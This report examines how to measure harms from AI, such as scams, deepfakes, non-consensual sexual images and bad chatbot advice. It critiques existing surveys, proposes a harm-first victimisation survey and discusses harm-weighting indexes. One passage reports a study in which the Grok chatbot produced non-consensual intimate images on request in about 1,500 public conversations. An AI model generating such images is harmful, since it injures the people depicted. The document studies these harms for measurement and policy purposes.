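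In the survey, 67% of respondents said they had experienced at least one of four online harms at least a few times, and 39% said they had experienced at least one many times. The most commonly reported harm was false information (61%), followed by financial fraud and deepfakes (58% each) and content promoting violence, abuse or hate (39%).

The question was about online harms that "may have been" AI-generated, so these very high rates may include harms that didn't involve AI. For each of the four harms, at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI had generated what they encountered. Someone who remembered a fake text about a missed parcel could answer yes, even if a person had written it.

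Seeing a deepfake is also different from being harmed by it. A fake video of a politician taking a bribe harms the politician and perhaps anyone who believes it, but many viewers will scroll past unaffected. The fraud figure probably includes many people who received a fraudulent message and deleted it. In Australia, only 11.4% of computer users had suffered online fraud or a scam in the past 12 months. The British results have no stated reference period, so some respondents may have counted experiences from many years ago.

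Among people aged 18 to 24, 85% had encountered deepfakes, probably because of how much time they spend on social media. The figure is little help in identifying who is harmed. Men reported more encounters than women. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that women may post less and avoid some online discussions because they fear abuse, which would partly explain their lower figure.

### Asking about the harm first and AI second

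An Australian survey of teenagers, reported in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026), has a weaker sample but much better questions. In March and April 2026, the researchers asked 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 whether anyone had ever used the internet or a phone to share sexual images of them without their consent. They asked only those who said yes whether AI was involved, so victims don't need to think of their experience as an "AI harm" to report it, and people who dislike AI have no particular reason to report more incidents.

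In the survey, 6.4% had had sexual images shared without consent, and 26.0% of those said AI was involved. The share of all respondents is therefore

0.064 × 0.260 ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7%. That is only about 31 people in the sample, but it would be roughly 16,000 nationally, since Australia has nearly a million people of that age. The margin of error on the 26.0% alone means the true share could be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.2%.

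The survey also covered adults who had asked respondents online to talk about sex or send sexual images. This had happened to 11.3% of respondents, and 8.6% of that group said AI was involved, which is about 1% of everyone surveyed.

Cubitt and colleagues found that 33.9% were at least moderately worried that someone might use AI to make a fake image of them or someone they cared about. That is about 20 times the 1.7%, but the worry question also covered other people and nonsexual fakes. If victims were distributed at random, a group of 25 teenagers would have about a 34% chance of including at least one.

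However, victims tend to cluster among friends. Among respondents with a friend who had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI, 29.6% had experienced it themselves. Because of this clustering, fewer teenagers know a victim than the calculation implies, and those who do are at much greater risk themselves. Only 3.9% of respondents said that they or a friend had experienced this kind of victimisation. This figure is probably too low, because victims don't tell all their friends, but it suggests that most of the worried teenagers had not seen the harm happen to anyone close to them.

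### How far to trust the Australian figures

The teenagers came from an online panel. The researchers sent 39,196 invitations, filled quotas for age, sex and place of residence, and weighted the answers to match the population. But the sample could still be unrepresentative. Teenagers who join survey panels may spend more time online, where offenders can reach them, and those with the worst experiences may have avoided a survey on this subject.

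Cubitt and colleagues counted victims who answered "I don't know" or "Prefer not to say" as cases without AI. In InDaily's *Child abuse reported to AI chat bots before SA parents* (2026), Cubitt calls the resulting share an "underestimate". If a quarter of victims had given one of those answers, excluding them would have raised the share from 26% to 35%.

This choice guards against only one kind of error, because victims can also blame AI wrongly. A boy who sent someone a real photograph may find it less embarrassing to say that it was a fake. The survey also defined AI involvement broadly, including altered voices and chatbot text, so a blackmailer who shared a genuine photograph and used ChatGPT to write the threats would count. But the survey missed fakes that nobody shared, and a girl whose face someone had put on another body might not think of the result as a sexual image "of you".

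A similar Australian study in 2021 found that sexual images of 7.6% of respondents had been shared without their consent, slightly more than in 2026. The samples differ, so the fall may not be real, but there is no sign that apps for making fake nudes have caused a surge in the total. AI may have changed how some offenders get the images more than how many teenagers they victimise.

Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated victimisation disproportionately targets boys. Among victims of image sharing, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls said AI was involved. These percentages represent about 18 boys and 13 girls, and their margins of error overlap. Because girls were more often victims, the gap was smaller across the whole survey, at about 1.9% of all boys and 1.5% of all girls. A handful of different answers could have reversed that order. The gap was wider for sexual requests from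 adults, but that comparison involves about 15 boys and four girls. Designing a prevention campaign around either result would be risky.

### Who the teenagers told

Most victims (65.7%) had told somebody. Cubitt and colleagues report that 13.2% told authorities, a group that includes teachers, doctors, counsellors, police and helplines, but this appears to be a share of the 188 victims who told anyone, not of all 288. That would be about 25 people, or one victim in twelve. Even if these authorities passed on every case, official records would leave out more than 90% of the victims.

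About 35 victims had told a chatbot about the abuse, or 18.7% of those who told anyone. InDaily reported that young people tell AI about abuse more often than they tell their parents, teachers or police. The comparison with parents is wrong, since 43.3% of those who told anyone had told a parent. The comparison with authorities is based on small numbers, with about 35 victims telling a chatbot and 25 telling authorities.

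Some of the study's other figures on disclosure conflict. Only 18.9% of victims who told an AI are reported to have also told a human, which would mean that about 28 confided only in a chatbot. But 65.7% of victims told anyone at all and 64.6% told at least one human, so at most about three could have confided only in a chatbot. The results for boys and girls telling friends and parents also seem to be reversed, because they match the totals only if they are swapped.

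### Altered sexual images of adults

The largest survey of adults is out of date, but it shows how much the wording of questions affects the results. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports the answers of 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. Of these, 8.0% said that, since they turned 18, someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. Follow-up questions covered whether the material was a video and, if so, a deepfake. Only 1.2% of all respondents said that someone had made deepfake pornography of them.

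Neither figure is a good estimate of AI abuse today. The 8.0% includes crude edits made with ordinary software, while the 1.2% leaves out still images, which a classmate with a "nudify" app is likely to make. These apps have also become much easier to find since 2023.

Survey results also depend on the period covered. In the survey, 3.7% of the Australians had been victims of deepfake pornography since turning 18, counting threats and sharing as well as creation. That is compatible with the 0.5% of Australian computer users who reported fake photos or videos of themselves in 2025, because the lower figure covers only 12 months.

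Men were more likely than women to report altered sexual images of themselves (9.4% versus 6.6%). But among victims of any kind of image-based sexual abuse, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to say the abuse had damaged their mental health. Men more often said they were fine with it or found it funny, and one Australian described it as army friends having a laugh. About two in five victims reported none of the harms on the survey's list. Umbach and colleagues warn that women may be less likely to find out about the images, because men sometimes share them privately among themselves.

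Surveys miss victims who never find out they were harmed, but researchers can sometimes count what users ask an AI system to do. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines 50,041 public conversations on the social network X in which people asked the chatbot Grok for images. Reviewers confirmed 1,526 likely cases, or about 3%, in which a user explicitly requested a non-consensual intimate image and Grok produced one. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

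The study counts conversations rather than people, so one celebrity could account for dozens of them. It also can't cover what people generate in private. Still, the AI Incident Database added only 12 entries worldwide on sexual imagery from May to July 2026.

### How many people scammers cheat

Surveys on scams reach many more people, but their results vary enormously:

- Nine in ten Americans have encountered a cyber scam, according to a Consumer Reports study described in CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*.
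- In a February 2026 poll, 58% of American adults said they received suspected scams every day, and about three in ten had lost money or personal information to one, reports Thomson-DeVeaux (2026), in *Americans are inundated with suspected scams*.
- The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) reports that 33% of adults experienced a scam in a single year.
- Only 6% were personally scammed in 2025, and another 4% lived with someone who was, according to Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*.

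The surveys probably used different definitions of a scam, because a third of adults in one year is hard to reconcile with three in ten over a lifetime. The lowest figure is probably the best guide to serious harm. It comes from a Stop Scams Alliance and Gallup survey of a random sample of 5,173 adults, and it counts people whom a scammer had tricked into losing money or giving access to a financial account.

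None of these figures isolates AI, but even the lowest leaves room for much unrecorded harm. That figure, six percent of American adults, is about 15 million people. If AI played a part in only one in a hundred of those scams, about 150,000 Americans were cheated with its help in 2025. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents of every kind worldwide that year, although some had many victims.

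The surveys also help to explain why older people might fear scams more than their losses seem to justify. Thomson-DeVeaux reports that about seven in ten Americans aged 60 and over hear from a suspected scammer every day, compared with 58% of all adults. Yet the Aspen Institute found that people of different ages fell victim at similar rates. Frequent scam attempts give older people good reason to feel targeted, even if they lose no money.

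Scam victims are more likely to tell their bank than the police. In a survey described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 58% of scam victims told their bank or card company, 28% told local or state police, and 15% told federal law enforcement. Among victims in the Gallup survey who didn't report a scam, 75% thought reporting it would not help them get their money back.

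### Lost jobs, unfair decisions and chatbots

The broadest comparison of worry with experience is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covers 47 countries. Across 13 possible outcomes of AI, an average of 79% of people were at least moderately concerned and 43% had "personally experienced or observed" the outcome. These are six of the 13:

| Outcome | At least moderately concerned | Experienced or observed |
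|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks | 85% | 44% |
| Loss of human interaction | 83% | 55% |
| Misinformation | 82% | 52% |
| Job loss | 80% | 42% |
| Inaccurate results | 77% | 54% |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68% | 31% |

The second column is almost useless as a count of victims because the words "or observed" include people who were not harmed themselves. AI has clearly not cost 42% of people their jobs. If a bank replaces 200 clerks with AI, the clerks, their families and their remaining colleagues can all say they have observed job loss, and perhaps so can people who saw the story on television.

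The ranking is more useful. People were generally more concerned about the outcomes they had most often experienced or observed, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 across the 13 outcomes. Worry may reflect real experience, but heavy news coverage of an outcome could also raise both concern about it and the number of people who report experiencing or observing it. Inaccurate results were the main exception, ranking second for experience but tenth for concern, perhaps because people get used to a chatbot's mistakes and stop finding them alarming.

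Bias came last in both columns, but this may only mean that people can't see it, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. The Ada Lovelace Institute didn't ask Britons whether AI had assessed them for a loan or welfare benefits, because they would probably have found it hard to say. Only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits.

Researchers have better figures for exposure to chatbots than for harm from them. Cubitt and colleagues found that about 12% of the Australian teenagers told an AI about hurtful experiences at least once a week. In the British survey, 7% of people had used a mental health chatbot. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts this at about two million people, but 7% of British adults is nearly four million. Neither survey measured whether the conversations helped or harmed users.

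Some groups collect cases directly from victims. Digital Rights Watch's *AI Harms Register* (2026) is an online form on which Australians can describe harm they have suffered from AI, and the group plans to use the answers in its campaigns. A form like this can reveal a harm that no survey designer had thought of, but not how common the harm is, because the share of victims who fill it in is unknown.

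### Which harms are commoner than the records suggest, and which rarer than people fear

The view that records miss harm and the view that people overestimate it are usually presented as rivals, but both seem to be true of sexual deepfakes. The Australian survey implies thousands of teenage victims in Australia alone, while the AI Incident Database adds about four entries on sexual imagery a month for the whole world, so the records clearly miss nearly all cases. Yet about a third of the teenagers worried about fake images, while fewer than one in 25 said that AI had been involved in online sexual victimisation of themselves or a friend.

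There is strong evidence that incident records miss harm from scams, and only weak evidence that people exaggerate it. So many people lose money to scams every year that the fear has a real basis, though nobody has a good estimate of AI's share. Inaccurate answers from AI are the most likely example of a harm that people underrate, though most of these mistakes are presumably trivial.

Loss of human contact, the most commonly experienced outcome in the 47 countries, would rarely qualify as an incident. This supports the view that people's worries about AI extend beyond personal danger. It also suggests that these wider worries are more than symbolic, because a customer who can no longer reach a person at the bank has lost something real. The surveys can't show whether people worry too much or too little about job loss and automated decisions, because the job-loss count combines people who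 lost jobs with people who saw others lose them, and the count of automated decisions includes only those people noticed.

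## How a victimisation survey for AI harms would work

No existing survey interviews a random sample of the population to count the people AI has harmed. Statisticians in the United States and in England and Wales have spent decades developing such surveys for burglary and assault, and an AI survey could use most of their methods. AI harms are harder to count because victims often can't tell whether AI was involved, and many of the harms are so rare that mistaken answers can outnumber real cases.

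### Choosing whom to interview

The Crime Survey for England and Wales samples addresses from a national list of postal addresses. At each one, interviewers choose one person aged 16 or over at random, and they can't interview a more willing relative instead. The Office for National Statistics reports 31,350 interviews in the year to March 2026.

This is much slower than an online panel, but panels probably include too many heavy internet users. They also leave out people who never go online, who can still be victims, for example if a scammer clones a grandson's voice and calls their landline.

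Even with random selection, refusals can bias the results. The English survey's response rate was 48%, down from 64% in the year to March 2020, and in 2022 its figures temporarily lost their official accreditation because of low response. Weighting can correct for having too few young men in the sample, but not for missing scam victims who refuse to take part because they have become wary of strangers.

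The English survey also leaves out student halls and care homes. The American one includes student dormitories, which would be better for a survey of AI harms because young adults encounter deepfakes most. Children need a separate survey, since an adult one would miss the school pupils who appear in several of the known cases of fake nudes. English interviewers stopped questioning 10- to 15-year-olds in April 2025, while statisticians develop an online survey that draws its sample from school records.

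### Asking about the harm before AI

Like the Australian survey of teenagers, an AI survey should ask about the harm before asking about AI. If an interviewer began with "Has AI harmed you in the past year?", a woman who had paid a caller using an AI clone of her son's voice might say no, because she thinks of it as fraud.

Crime statisticians have the same problem with legal terms. American interviewers ask people what happened rather than whether they were victims of robbery. They ask whether the person was there, whether anyone attacked or threatened them, and whether the offender took anything. An algorithm then assigns the type of crime, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Crime Victimization Survey, 2016 Technical Documentation* (2017). When the Office for National Statistics interviewed 28 people about how they think about crime, it found that they used "theft"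 and "robbery" interchangeably, even though both words are less vague than "AI".

Asking about the harm first also keeps the survey's results comparable over time. Scammers will change their tools, but "tricked you into sending money" should mean much the same in ten years. Small changes in wording can ruin a comparison. During the pandemic, English statisticians added harassment and intimidation to their question about threats. They recorded more offences with the new question, but nobody could tell whether more offences had taken place, and the statisticians later went back to the old wording.

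The opening questions should also help people remember incidents. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Crime Victimization Survey Redesign Questionnaire* breaks theft into short questions about things people carry, things they wear, and things in their home, on their property or in a vehicle. Questions about scams could similarly cover fake shops, fake investments, callers who pose as relatives, and online romances. English statisticians, by contrast, want to replace a question that lists fists, weapons and kicks with one about whether anyone "physically hurt you", partly because examples can narrow what people think of. Designers of an AI survey could pilot both approaches and keep the one that finds more genuine cases.

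These questions, for an interview in December 2026, follow the harm-first rule:

| Harm | Opening question | Later question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scam | Since 1 December 2025, has anyone tricked you into sending money or giving them access to an account? | Did the person use AI to produce a voice, picture, video or message? |
| Intimate image | Since 1 December 2025, has anyone made, shared or threatened to share a sexual picture or video that showed you, or seemed to, without your agreement? | Was it real, altered or completely made up? Did the person use AI to make it? |
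| Chatbot interaction | Since 1 December 2025, has any advice or conversation about your health, money or personal life led to you being harmed or harming yourself? | Who or what was it with: someone you know, a professional, a website, a chatbot or something else? |
| Refused application | Since 1 December 2025, has anyone turned you down for a job, loan, home, insurance policy or benefit? | Did a person make the decision, a computer, or both, or can you not tell? How do you know? |

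The words "or seemed to" in the second question cover fakes that put a victim's face on someone else's body, and "made" covers fakes that nobody shared. The Australian survey of teenagers could have missed both. Respondents should answer this question and the one about chatbots privately on a tablet, because victims of sexual and domestic violence often won't tell an interviewer face to face.

The question about refusals is the weakest of the four. Most refusals by lenders and employers have ordinary reasons, so a yes doesn't show that the respondent was treated unfairly. The answers would mainly show how many people face such decisions and how few know how they were made.

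### A detailed form for each event

Anyone who answers yes then completes a form about the event. In England, interviewers fill in up to six forms per person, and the last three forms are shorter. They start with the less common crimes in case the person has more than six to report. Trained coders then read the forms and decide whether each event was a crime and, if so, what kind.

A survey form on AI harms would need to cover what happened and when, who was responsible, what part AI played, what the victim lost and how the harm affected them. It should also record whether the victim told the police, their bank, the company that runs the AI system or a journalist. Researchers could then start to estimate the recording rate for each type of harm.

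Coders also use the forms to catch mistakes. Most of the fraud reports they reject come from people who were not the intended victim. Someone contacted by a scammer counts as a victim only if they responded in some way, such as by clicking on a link. A survey of AI harms would need the same rule to distinguish a father who paid a fake kidnapper from a neighbour who hung up on one. It could count attempts separately.

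One event can fit two questions. If a blackmailer makes a fake nude of a student and she pays him, she could report it under both the intimate image question and the scam question. The planned English questionnaire lets people report everything, then asks which things happened at the same time. Only the most serious offence in each event then goes on to a form.

### Memory, dates and repeated events

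The American crime survey covers the past six months and the English one covers the past 12. People remember recent events better, but asking about a longer period finds more victims of a rare harm. The American survey's supplement on identity theft covers 12 months, and an AI survey should do the same.

People tend to remember events as more recent than they were, which statisticians call telescoping. Suppose someone lost money to a scam in October 2025 but thinks it happened in January 2026. An interviewer who asked about events since 1 December 2025 would wrongly count the scam.

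American interviewers ask for the month of each event. If the answer is the first month of the period, or the person doesn't know, they ask whether it happened before or after a particular date, and drop the event if the person still can't say. They interview the same households every six months, up to seven times, which lets them check whether someone has already reported an event. English interviewers had a paper calendar to help people remember, but didn't find it useful, and an online version confused people. The planned English questionnaire repeats the start date in every opening question instead.

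Telescoping may be a small problem. When the Office for National Statistics tried interviewing the same people in successive years, likely telescoping accounted for only 0.2 to 0.4% of the crime they reported. But analysts looked for events that a person had reported in both interviews, so they would have missed a 14-month-old scam that someone described as 11 months old in their first interview.

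Repeated events cause a different problem, because one victim can account for most of the total. If a sample includes ten victims of fake sexual images, nine might say that it happened once, while the tenth says that a former partner posted 191 images on separate days. The total would be 200 events, but only nine if the survey had happened to miss the tenth victim.

English statisticians used to count at most five events in a series, which would make the total in this example 14. This limit kept the figures steady from year to year but hid much of the violence against people whom the same offender attacked repeatedly, such as women with violent partners. Since 2018 they have used a higher limit for crimes that people often suffer repeatedly, and they also publish totals without a limit. For stalking, domestic abuse and sexual assault, they estimate only the number of victims.

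An AI survey should do the same for intimate images and chatbot harms, and use prevalence as its main measure. It could still ask roughly how often the harm happened, since one bad conversation with a chatbot is different from a hundred. When a person reports four or more events of one kind, the planned English questionnaire treats them as a series and asks for details of only the latest. An AI survey that followed this rule would also spare victims from describing every image.

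### How sure victims are that AI was involved

After establishing what happened, the interviewer asks whether AI was involved and records one of four answers: "certain", "suspected", "no" or "cannot tell". Respondents must be able to answer "cannot tell", because if they have to guess, their guesses will reflect whatever has been in the news. These answers must also be counted separately from "no", or the estimate will be too low.

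Suppose that 300 of 10,000 respondents lost money to a scam in the past 12 months. Of these, 30 are certain that AI was involved, 60 suspect it, 120 say it wasn't and 90 can't tell. The lower estimate counts only those who are certain:

30 ÷ 10,000 = 0.3%

The upper estimate counts everyone who didn't say no:

(30 + 60 + 90) ÷ 10,000 = 1.8%

Statisticians should publish both figures, because either one alone would mislead. A minister who saw only the 0.3% might think AI scams were a minor problem, and a journalist who reported only the 1.8% would be presenting 90 people's uncertainty as evidence.

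The true figure could also lie outside the range. A victim can be certain and wrong, perhaps because the caller was just a good mimic, and people who say no may have missed a convincing fake. Researchers could test this by asking a few hundred victims for permission to examine their recordings, messages and pictures. The percentages in this table are invented, but they show how the results could narrow the range:

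| Victim's answer | Victims | Share in which experts find AI | Estimated AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| Suspected | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| No | 120 | 5% | 6 |
| Cannot tell | 90 | 30% | 27 |
| Total | 300 | | 87 |

The best estimate would then be 0.87%, but it would depend on victims having kept the evidence, and people who delete a humiliating video may differ from people who save it. Experts can't always recognise AI-generated material either.

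The form should also record what AI did in each incident. A scammer who used a chatbot to correct his spelling might have succeeded without it, but one who cloned the voice of the victim's daughter probably couldn't have. If the form distinguishes these cases, researchers can use the same data whether they define AI harm broadly or narrowly.

The range will be much wider for some harms than for others. People usually know whether they were talking to a chatbot, but almost everyone refused by a lender will answer "cannot tell", and an upper estimate that includes nearly all refused applicants would be useless.

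### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose that 1% of people have really suffered a harm. The survey detects 80% of them, and 2% of everyone else say yes by mistake, because they misread the question or remember something from three years ago. The share who say yes is

(1% × 80%) + (99% × 2%) = 0.8% + 1.98% ≈ 2.8%

Out of 10,000 people, 80 of the 100 victims and 198 of the 9,900 non-victims would say yes. The survey would therefore report almost three times the true figure, and fewer than a third of the positive answers would come from victims. Mistakes by non-victims matter this much because non-victims outnumber victims 99 to 1. If the harm affected 30% of people, the same error rates would produce a slightly low estimate of 25.4%.

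Statisticians can correct the estimate if they know the error rates:

true prevalence = (reported share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

With the figures above, this gives 1% again. But if they assumed a false positive rate of 1.5%, they would calculate a prevalence of 1.6%, and if they assumed 2.5%, they would get 0.4%. Researchers rarely know a survey's false positive rate that precisely.

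A better approach is to use the detailed form to remove false reports. If coders rejected 90% of the false reports and wrongly rejected 5% of the real ones, 76 real cases and about 20 false ones would remain, so nearly four in five would be real. Most polls on AI have no such form, so their estimates of rare harms are probably too high, even though victims also forget or conceal harms.

Rare harms also need large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in prevalence from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, the number of people needed in each wave is about

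*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| Change in true prevalence | Errors in the answers | People needed per wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 2.0% | None | 2,300 |
| 1.0% to 1.3% | None | 20,000 |
| 1.0% to 1.3% | 80% detected, 2% false positives | 81,000 |
| 0.10% to 0.13% | None | 200,000 |

A survey of 2,300 people could detect a doubling in the rate of harm, but detecting a 30% rise would take almost nine times as many people. False positives quadruple the required sample because they add noise and hide part of the rise. Designing the forms carefully is therefore likely to be a better use of money than interviewing more people.

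All these figures assume simple random sampling. National surveys usually interview people in clusters to save on travel and then weight the answers, which makes the results less precise. If that raised the required sample by half, the figure in the second row would become 30,000 people, about the size of the whole English crime survey. At that survey's 48% response rate, interviewers would have to approach more than 60,000 people.

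### Adding a module to an existing survey

Few governments would pay for a second survey of that size. The Office for National Statistics wanted to double its crime survey to about 60,000 interviews but concluded that it couldn't afford or manage enough interviewers. Adding a module to an existing survey is much cheaper because its staff have already found the addresses and persuaded people to take part. Most respondents would answer no to nearly every opening question and finish the module within minutes.

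The United States has added supplements on other new problems to its National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS). *The Future of the NCVS* mentions supplements on stalking and fraud. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, helped develop and fund the identity theft supplement, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supporting Statement for National Crime Victimization Survey*. The Commission now uses the results to decide which groups to warn. A consumer or AI regulator could fund an AI module in the same way.

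A module has drawbacks. American supplements come at the end of the interview, when people are tired, and their results can take years to come out. Interviewers finished the identity theft supplement in December 2021, and the report came out in October 2023. The report on the fraud supplement of late 2017 came out in April 2021. AI tools change so quickly that results this old would describe scams and chatbots that people no longer encounter. England published its first fraud estimates faster, nine months after adding the questions.

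Questions about scams and intimate images belong in a crime survey, but a chatbot's bad advice may not be a crime, so questions about chatbots would fit better in a health survey. Questions about refused applications would fit better in a survey of employment or household finances. The surveys would all have to cover the same dates and offer the same answers on attribution for their results to be comparable.

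Whoever runs the module should settle the opening questions early and then keep them fixed. When the Bureau of Justice Statistics redesigned its survey, it gave half of the households the old questionnaire and half the new one throughout 2024, so that it could measure the effect of the change. That was sensible, but it made the estimates less precise because the usable sample was only about half its normal size, as jasher explains in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*. The later questions about AI can change more often because they don't affect the total number of victims.

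Surveying people online could make larger samples affordable. The Office for National Statistics plans to test a separate sample of people who mostly answer online, and expects it to bring in more young adults. But there would be no interviewer to notice when someone reports the same scam twice.

### Measuring worry against experience

The same survey could measure how far people's fears differ from their experience, which polls and incident databases can't do even when researchers combine them. The questions on worry, perceived risk and victimisation have to cover the same person, event and period to avoid the mismatches in the Australian figures on location tracking.

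Crime surveys don't quite match their questions about worry to their questions about experience. The Bureau of Justice Statistics asks, "How worried are you about being mugged or robbed in your local area?" That question has no time limit and covers only the local area, while the bureau's crime questions cover events anywhere in the past six months.

A matched set for scams could read:

- **Worry.** "In the past 12 months, how often have you worried that someone would trick you into sending money or giving them access to an account?"
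- **Perceived risk.** "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that someone will do this to you in the next 12 months?"
- **Experience.** "In the past 12 months, has anyone done this to you?"

Percentage estimates are more useful than answers of "likely" or "unlikely" because researchers can average them and compare the average with prevalence. If people put their chance of losing money to a scam over the next year at 12% on average, and 3% do lose money, their average estimate was four times the actual rate. Researchers need to interpret the average carefully because some people say 50% when they mean they have no idea.

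Researchers could then ask people about AI scams in particular and compare their average expectation with the attribution range. If the range were 0.3% to 1.8%, an average of 1% would give no reason to call people mistaken. An average of 12% would be too high even if AI had been involved in every doubtful case.

A survey could check these expectations by interviewing the same people a year later, but many of them would drop out. In the English test of repeat interviews, fewer than 40% of those asked for a second interview took part. The share of people under 25 fell from 5.2% in the first sample to 1.5% in the third. Estimates of total crime were 34 to 42% higher from second interviews than from first interviews, perhaps partly because victims were more willing to continue. The later interviews were also by phone rather than face to face, so the statisticians couldn't tell how much each factor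 contributed to the difference.

A new sample would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could compare what people over 60 expected in 2026 with what a new sample of people over 60 experienced in 2027. They would learn whether the group as a whole was too worried, though not whether the most worried people in it were the most at risk.

Question order also matters. The National Academies note that in an earlier American redesign, statisticians tried having people think about feelings such as anger or fear before the crime questions, to prompt more reports. Questions about worry could also prompt more reports, and describing a painful event could make people more worried afterwards. Half the sample should therefore answer the general worry questions first, and the other half last. Questions about AI scams should come at the end for everyone, because they would reveal the survey's subject.

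### What a survey would miss

Even a very good household survey would miss some of the most serious harms, and each needs another method:

| Harm | Why a survey misses it | What could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair automated scoring | Victims don't notice it | Audits of the system and its decisions |
| Deaths | Nobody can interview the victim | Coroners' and hospital records |
| Damage to elections or institutions | Individuals can't observe the effect | Platform data, experiments and long-running studies of trust |
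| Harm to organisations | Interviewers visit households | Business surveys |
| Catastrophe | It hasn't happened | Reports of near misses, safety tests and forecasts |

Audits can find harm that no victim suspects. If a credit-scoring model lowered the chance of a loan from 60% to 55% in certain postcodes, an auditor could detect the difference by comparing about 1,500 applicants from those postcodes with as many equally creditworthy applicants from elsewhere. Auditors with access to the model could also submit the same application twice, changing only the postcode, to see whether the model's score changes. They would need the lender's cooperation or a law requiring it.

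Administrative records count deaths but rarely include information about AI. A coroner may record a suicide without knowing that the person had discussed it with a chatbot for weeks. To find out, coroners would need to ask the family about chatbots and have the power to obtain the conversations. Even then, a record of chatbot use wouldn't prove that the chatbot contributed to the death.

Voters can report seeing a fake video of a candidate, but they can't reliably say whether it changed their vote. Researchers could use a platform's records to count how many people saw the video, and run an experiment to estimate how much such videos change opinions. A slow loss of trust in courts or newspapers would be harder to attribute to AI, because so much else affects that trust.

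The Home Office runs a separate survey of crime against businesses in England and Wales. The United States dropped its own in 1977, largely to save money. An AI version could ask firms about clones of executives' voices, data deleted by AI agents, and break-ins by AI systems. Firms may not want to admit to any of these, so the agency that runs the survey would have to promise not to identify them.

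A household survey can't estimate the risk of a catastrophe, so governments have to rely on forecasts, developers' reports of near misses, and tests of what AI systems can do.

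## Using survey results to set governance priorities

To decide which AI harm to tackle first, a government needs to know how many people each harm affects, how badly it affects them, and how much of it anyone could prevent. A survey might show that bad chatbot advice harms fifty times as many people as fake sexual images do, but that result would cover only the first of these.

### Weighting crimes by sentence

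Police statistics have the same problem, because a murder and a stolen chocolate bar each count as one crime. Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud proposed in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (2016) to weight each crime by the sentence that English guidelines give as the starting point for a first offender, converted into days in prison. A homicide scores 5,475 days, or 15 years. A rape scores 1,825, a robbery 365, a house burglary 20 and a shop theft 2. If the starting point is a fine, the score is the time it would take to earn the money at the minimum wage. The first version of the index scored about 700 offences, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*.

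The country's total is the sum of each crime type's score multiplied by the number of crimes of that type. From 2002/03 to 2011/12, the number of crimes in Sherman and colleagues' example fell by 37%, but the weighted total fell by only 21%. Police recorded 221,144 fewer stolen vehicles and 3,113 more rapes, and on this scale the extra rapes outweigh the drop in vehicle thefts.

Weighting can't fix gaps in the records, and it can increase their effect on the total. If rape victims had become more willing to go to the police, each additional report would have added 1,825 days to the total even if the number of rapes had stayed the same.

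Sherman and colleagues chose sentencing guidelines because a body set up by Parliament had already approved them, they cost nothing to use, and they don't depend on who committed the crime. They rejected victim surveys as the basis for a complete index because surveys miss rare and very serious events, including homicide. An AI harm index based on surveys would have the same gap unless it also included deaths from coroners' records.

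Criminal sentences are a poor measure of AI harms in other ways. Much of the harm a chatbot can do to its user is not a crime, so it carries no sentence. The worked example also counts every fraud as 20 days, whether the victim lost £30 to a fake shop or an entire pension to a cloned voice.

Countries without sentencing guidelines have had to find other ways to weight crimes. *Designing the Swedish Crime Harm Index* (Kärrholm, Neyroud and Smaaland, 2020) compared five possible scales, including the assessments of a panel of judges, the minimum and maximum penalties in law, and the sentences courts had imposed. For AI harms that aren't crimes, only something like the panel would work, and it should probably include doctors and victims as well as judges.

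### Asking victims how bad it was

In the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Developing a harm index for individual victims of cybercrime* (2025), Isabella Voce and Anthony Morgan build a harm index from victims' own accounts. They use the 2023 Australian Cybercrime Survey to score 17 types of cybercrime on 34 possible practical, health, social, financial and legal consequences. The score for each crime depends on how many of its victims suffered each consequence and how severe they said it was.

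Online stalking and harassment ranked as the most harmful type of cybercrime. The index also shows that judging cybercrime by money alone would be misleading. Voce and Morgan found that 82% of victims had lost no money in their most recent incident, and that these victims suffered 71% of all the harm. The smaller group who did lose money suffered nearly twice as much harm on average.

The ranking is less certain than it looks because some of the groups were small. Voce and Morgan's sample included 45 victims of stalking and harassment, 20 of ransomware, and 19 of investment and betting scams. Only seven people said someone had made fake videos or photos of them. The index counts these seven among 235 victims of impersonation, most of whom had a social media account hacked, so it has no separate score for deepfakes. A survey of AI harms would need to include many more victims of each kind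 of harm to rank the harms with confidence.

### How weighting can change the order

This illustration uses invented figures for three AI harms:

| Harm | Victims per 100,000 adults in a year | Average severity | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad chatbot advice | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| AI scam | 300 | 5 | 1,500 |
| Fake sexual image | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |

Weighted harm is the number of victims multiplied by their average severity score. Bad advice ranks first by number of victims but last by weighted harm. Scams rank first by weighted harm, and fake images rank last by number of victims.

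Small changes in the figures can change the order again. If the panel that set the weights had given fake images 40 points instead of 30, fake images would have ranked first with 1,600. Doubt about whether AI was involved can matter even more. If the true number of AI scam victims could be anywhere from 100 to 600, their weighted harm could be from 500 to 3,000, so scams might rank first or last. A government could still conclude from such figures that fake images deserve much more attention than a count of their 40 victims would justify, but not that scams are definitely the bigger problem.

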